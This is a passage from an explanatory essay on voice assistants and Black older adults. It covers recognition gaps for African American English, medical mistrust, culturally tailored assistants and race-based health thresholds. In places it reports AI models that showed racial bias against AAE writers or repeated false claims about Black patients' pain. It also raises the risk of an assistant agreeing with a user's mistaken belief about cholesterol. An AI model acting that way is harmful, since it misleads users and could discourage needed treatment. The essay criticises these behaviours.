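Koenecke and colleagues took their Black and white speakers from different collections of interviews, so the recordings may have differed in sound quality as well as speech. Their best evidence for dialect was a comparison among Black speakers. Recognition was worst for people from Princeville, a small town in North Carolina, while error rates for Black speakers from Rochester, New York, were close to those for white Californians. Koenecke's team attributed this to dialect, because the Princeville speakers used the most features of African American English.

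Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, offer another explanation: the way the interviews were recorded. The Princeville interviews were on magnetic tape, while those from most of the other places were recorded digitally. Whisper's error rate was 56% on the Princeville tapes and between 25% and 27% on digital interviews from two places in Georgia. Li and colleagues then tested Whisper on 316 utterances from a professionally made documentary in which Black residents of Princeville gave similar interviews, and the error rate was 29%.

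That large difference suggests that old tape accounts for much of Princeville's poor result. The comparison is imperfect, because the film features different people and a documentary maker chooses what to keep. Princeville's speech itself is also unusual. When Li and colleagues trained simple language models on transcripts from the other places, Princeville's transcripts were by far the hardest for most of the models to predict.

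In the same study, Li and colleagues trained Whisper further on the interviews. This lowered its average error rate on them from 34% to 27%, but its error rate on the documentary rose to 82%. A recogniser can apparently adapt to a particular set of recordings without getting better at the dialect, so researchers need to test it on speech from other sources.

Li and colleagues had no white speakers in their comparison, so they could not show how much of the racial gap would remain with recordings of equal quality. But Fair-Speech's participants all recorded themselves on phones for the same project, and the gap remained when Herron and colleagues removed the noisy recordings. The objection therefore weakens Koenecke's comparison between places, and perhaps the size of the gap she found, more than it weakens the finding that recognisers do worse with Black speakers.

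The Google Home therefore probably misrecognised some of Harrington's participants more often than it would have misrecognised white people of the same age. It is unknown how many of the failed questions this explains, and the error rates are no reason to rank dialect above inexperience as a cause.

### When Black and white users get the same errors

Recognition errors may also affect Black users more even when the error rate is the same for everyone. In *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Kimi Wenzel and colleagues randomly assigned 108 Black and white participants to a voice assistant programmed to make either many errors or few. Compared with Black participants who got few errors, those who got many were more self-conscious, had lower self-esteem, felt less positive and rated the technology less favourably. White participants did not show this pattern.

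The researchers set the error rates, so worse recognition of Black speech can't explain the result. That result supports Harrington's argument about cultural background more firmly than her own data on breakdowns do, but only as an account of how failures affect people. A Black user may take an unanswered question as another sign that the device was not made for people like her, even if the only reason it didn't answer was that she left out "Hey".

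## Trust, cultural relevance and what designers were asked to change

A person can distrust a smart speaker's health advice even when the device recognizes every word she says. She may doubt that the answer is accurate, or suspect that the company designed the device without considering people like her. She may also mistrust medicine, and therefore any machine that gives medical advice. These doubts need different remedies. Citing a reliable source may reassure someone who worries about accuracy, but it won't help if she thinks the source is working against her.

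Harrington and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the Google Home's answers, but do not report how many did. They write that many were sceptical about using it for health information. Some were reluctant to learn a new way of searching or missed having a screen, and others were unsure how accurate it was. In the only remark they quote about accuracy, P23 said she would use the device to check whether things she had heard were accurate. This is hard to read as distrust, and suggests that she saw the device as a way to check other sources.

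Harrington and Woodward report in their earlier abstract that trust in a source depended on the type of information people wanted. They give no counts and do not say which types people would trust a device with. Someone might, for example, accept a definition of bronchitis from a smart speaker but still want a pharmacist to confirm a dose. Participants also thought that conversational assistants would require less technical skill than other online sources, so they could doubt the answers and still have some enthusiasm for the device.

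Many participants in Chicago and Detroit also assumed from the start that such technology wasn't designed for them, and the breakdowns seemed to confirm this. Harrington and colleagues suspect that such experiences will put people off voice assistants in the long term, but a single trial could not test this.

### Mistrust of medicine

Baseman, Huda and Arriaga (2026), in *Designing with Medical Mistrust*, define medical mistrust as the belief that healthcare providers or institutions are acting against one's best interest, which is stronger than a lack of confidence. They trace it partly to the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld syphilis treatment from Black men between 1932 and 1972, but warn against treating Tuskegee as an isolated case. Hospitals were still legally segregated when most of today's older Black Americans were children, and Black patients with diabetes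 are still more likely to have a limb amputated instead of receiving a procedure to save it.

Researchers interviewed 16 people, 15 of them Black, in two publicly subsidised apartment buildings in a Southern city. Nearly all mistrusted drug companies or were sceptical about medicines. One resident said that neighbours took as many as 15 different pills. Medicines were one of the two most common subjects of health questions among the Chicago and Detroit participants, so a voice assistant would often be answering questions on a subject that many may already distrust.

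Some residents blamed doctors for a relative's death or amputation, while others thought that patients who ignored advice had only themselves to blame.

Baseman and colleagues also asked about an imaginary AI system that would help people with diabetes watch for foot ulcers. Trust depended on who was behind the system and what they wanted. "Anything a computer does, a man told it to do," one resident said. The researchers therefore recommend disclosing who made a health tool, who paid for it and who benefits. They regard mistrust as a reasonable form of protection and do not want designers to set out to reduce it. They cite evidence that existing ulcer-recognition models work less well on people of colour, so mistrust may be justified in this case.

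Validating mistrust can also be dangerous. One resident had stopped taking every prescribed medicine and took the doctor's later praise as proof that this was the right decision. Baseman and colleagues accept that reducing mistrust might improve people's health, but worry about dismissing those people's experience. An assistant could acknowledge why a person might doubt a drug while being clear about the risk of stopping it.

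Mistrust of doctors does not always extend to AI. Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026), in *Promise or Peril?*, surveyed 18 Black adults in the south-eastern United States in 2024, and 16 of them then took part in workshops. Of the 18, 78% expected that greater use of AI would reduce racial bias in medicine, compared with 44% in an earlier national survey. Even after the researchers had discussed AI bias with them, some said they would get fairer treatment from AI than from a white doctor, and one called AI "race-less". But bias can enter without a prejudiced doctor. One algorithm cited in the paper missed more than half of the Black patients who should have been flagged for extra care, because it estimated people's needs from what their healthcare had cost.

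Others in the workshops pointed out that AI would not remove the need to trust people. One woman said that even if a machine correctly detected a patient's pain, she would still have to rely on the medical staff to act on it.

These participants were probably more favourable to AI than most people. Google employed all three researchers and recruited from a pool of people who had volunteered for its studies. Most participants were under 45, and most already used AI at least moderately. Their hopes are a poor guide to the views of a 75-year-old in Detroit who has never used a smart speaker.

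### Would a Black-sounding assistant earn more trust?

Harrington and Egede (2023), in *Trust, Comfort and Relatability*, studied how Black older adults saw chatbots for health information. The chatbot's apparent race, age and gender affected how trustworthy and credible people found it, and they found Black chatbots more relatable. But Parker and colleagues, in summarising the study, add that changing the character's race did little to overcome long-standing distrust of healthcare and health technology.

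For *Black Older Adults' Perception of Using Voice Assistants* (2025), Green, Polite and colleagues showed 26 Black older adults videos of a voice assistant guiding someone through exercises after an illness, and then showed 15 of them storyboards of other uses. Most wanted the assistant to reflect Black culture. One woman objected to the idea of having "a white person in my house all day" giving her instructions.

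They disagreed about what that representation should be. One man wanted to replace the woman in the exercise video with Redd Foxx, a Black comedian known for his broad humour. Another man in the same group agreed that she should be more relatable but thought choosing Foxx went too far. Several people complained about the woman's slight Spanish accent, and one said her English was not clear enough. People who have been misjudged by speech technology can judge other speakers in similar ways, and a voice that suits one group can alienate another.

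No participant used a working assistant, so the study shows what people wanted to hear but not whether they would have believed it. Most participants had household incomes above $75,000, unlike the people Harrington's team set out to reach. Participants also raised worries that changing the assistant's voice would not settle, such as who would be liable if its advice injured them and whether a company would sell their data.

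For *Envisioning Equitable Speech Technologies for Black Older Adults* (2023), Brewer, Harrington and Heldreth held design workshops and interviews with 16 Black older adults. They found tensions between making voice technology fair, inclusive and representative. For instance, a voice assistant could make equally few recognition errors for everyone and still answer in a voice that none of the participants identified with. They also ask whether and how researchers can model cultural representation with large language models.

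Black technologists launched ChatBlackGPT, a text assistant, in June 2024 to tailor what an assistant knows as well as how it comes across. For *Exploring Culturally Informed AI Assistants*, Egede, Al Haque and colleagues (2025) asked it and ChatGPT 271 questions about Black and African diaspora culture. Both answered in a neutral or positive tone and organised their advice similarly. The researchers also found features distinctive to ChatBlackGPT, but they compared the content closely for only four questions, and no users judged the answers. ChatBlackGPT's answers were mostly at a college reading level, while ChatGPT's were closer to high-school level. The harder text would be a disadvantage for health advice that a smart speaker reads aloud.

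### Questions that mentioned race

Some participants in Chicago and Detroit wanted information specific to Black people. One asked how many people had the coronavirus and how many of them were people of color. P31 wanted to know which numbers to look for as an obese African American woman with pre-diabetes. Harrington and colleagues report that the Google Home often answered such questions with an apology, and suggest that search algorithms should be more culturally tailored. They do not count the questions or the failures. Both examples are also long, which may have caused the trouble instead. Repeating P31's question without the words "African American" would have shown whether the mention of race was the cause.

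A device can answer the coronavirus question by reading out public-health statistics, if it has them. P31's question is harder because it assumes that safe readings depend on race. Other participants believed this too, and Harrington and colleagues do not say whether it is correct.

US clinical guidance does not set different thresholds by race for the readings people asked about most. The American Diabetes Association defines pre-diabetes for everyone as a fasting blood glucose of 100 to 125 mg/dL, or an A1C (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) of 5.7% to 6.4%. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use a single threshold for high blood pressure, 130/80. Kidney specialists have moved away from adjusting results by race. In 2021 two leading US kidney organisations recommended dropping a correction that made Black patients' kidney function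 look better than that of other patients with the same test result, which could delay Black patients' treatment.

Race or ancestry can still be relevant to the answer. Black Americans have a higher risk of type 2 diabetes, and sickle cell trait, which is more common among people of African descent, can make some A1C tests misleading. Instead of just apologizing, a good voice assistant would give P31 the standard numbers, explain that they are the same for everyone, and suggest she ask her doctor about the trait.

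Tailoring that accepts a user's assumptions unchecked could do harm. A participant in Green and colleagues' study said that a cholesterol level doctors consider high for white people is normal for Black people. The researchers respond that cholesterol affects the two groups differently. But a difference in risk does not make a high reading normal, and an assistant that agreed with this participant might discourage someone from seeking treatment. Language models can also introduce racial errors themselves. Green and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which some models repeated the false idea that Black people feel less pain.

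### Recognising AAE

The most concrete of Harrington and colleagues' four recommendations is to recognise dialects such as AAE in the design of voice technology. This would not have helped P39, whose questions failed because they lacked the word "Hey", and the authors do not estimate how many breakdowns it would have prevented. The higher error rates that other researchers have measured for Black speakers are stronger evidence for the recommendation.

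Training a system to recognise AAE requires recordings of it. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues point out that AAE varies by region, generation and gender, and that its slang changes. A recogniser trained mostly on young speakers could therefore work less well for older ones. Of the 44 papers they reviewed, 31 came from machine learning and language processing and only two from linguistics. They found plenty of technical work on bias but little on giving speakers a say in how companies collect and use their speech.

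Google and Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, D.C., collected about 600 hours of speech from AAE speakers around the country for Project Elevate Black Voices. Howard owns the recordings and controls their licensing, giving priority to other historically Black institutions, while Google may use them to improve its products. This arrangement gives a Black institution more control over such data than speakers usually have, but it doesn't give the people who were recorded a say in what Google builds.

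Even a perfect transcript may not bring equal treatment, because a language model now interprets it. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in AAE and in Standard American English and asked about the people who wrote them. The models matched AAE writers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to recommend convicting them in hypothetical trials. Those models are now old, and the tests did not involve health advice. Egede and colleagues cite a more relevant study, on Black women's use of AI to learn about HIV, in which ChatGPT's tone differed with the user's race.

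### Experience, conversation and the standard itself

Harrington and colleagues also ask designers to stop seeing older and racially minoritised people mainly in terms of what they lack. Participants had decades of practice at adapting their speech, and the researchers treat this as knowledge that designers could use. It is somewhat awkward to praise a skill that people acquired because others would not accept how they spoke. The researchers reduce this problem by proposing that Black elders help design the devices, so that elders need the skill less. But emphasising strengths could also lead designers to neglect ordinary help, such as teaching people the wake phrase.

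Harrington and her co-authors suggest that Black older adults help design the conversation itself so that it feels more natural. Users could already choose a celebrity voice, such as actress Issa Rae's, but they still had to phrase their requests like commands. The authors acknowledge the main objection, that people may find a very human-like assistant creepy or tell it things that someone could exploit. They reply that a clear difference between human and machine helps to set boundaries, and that designers should examine the ethics of human-like conversation. They do not say at what point an assistant becomes too natural. That question is more pressing now that assistants can hold long conversations, especially with people who live alone and are worried about their health.

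Baseman and colleagues observe that giving a community more influence over a design usually means asking its members for more time and effort. The disagreement over Redd Foxx shows that a few participants cannot represent the tastes of a whole community.

The most ambitious recommendation is to question why one variety of English should be the standard. Harrington and colleagues draw on Ruha Benjamin, a sociologist of race and technology who calls for rewriting "the dominant cultural codes rather than simply code-switching". They describe this as a long-term process of divesting from colonial power. Their examples are more practical, such as teaching speech systems the Black ways of using language that April Baker-Bell describes. One of these is semantic inversion, in which a word takes on its opposite meaning.

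An engineer can measure and narrow a recognition gap, but the paper offers no test for whether a product has stopped imposing a standard. Semantic inversion, such as using "bad" to mean "good", also needs care in medicine, where a misreading could matter a great deal. The recommendation to stop imposing a standard is most useful as a check on the others, because a company could train its recogniser on AAE and still have the assistant treat AAE as a deviation to convert into proper English.

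Harrington's later work puts more emphasis on when not to build a tool. In their 2026 paper, Parker and colleagues warn against counting heavy use by marginalised groups as success. They describe a "harmful reliance" in which people with poor access to healthcare depend on an AI tool that damages their well-being and works less well than the care other people receive. They ask whether anyone should build such a tool if no safeguard could prevent serious harm.

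Harrington and her colleagues take their participants' optimism seriously without treating every suggestion as a product to build. They argue that someone who asks for a mental health chatbot is also saying they want disparities in mental health addressed.
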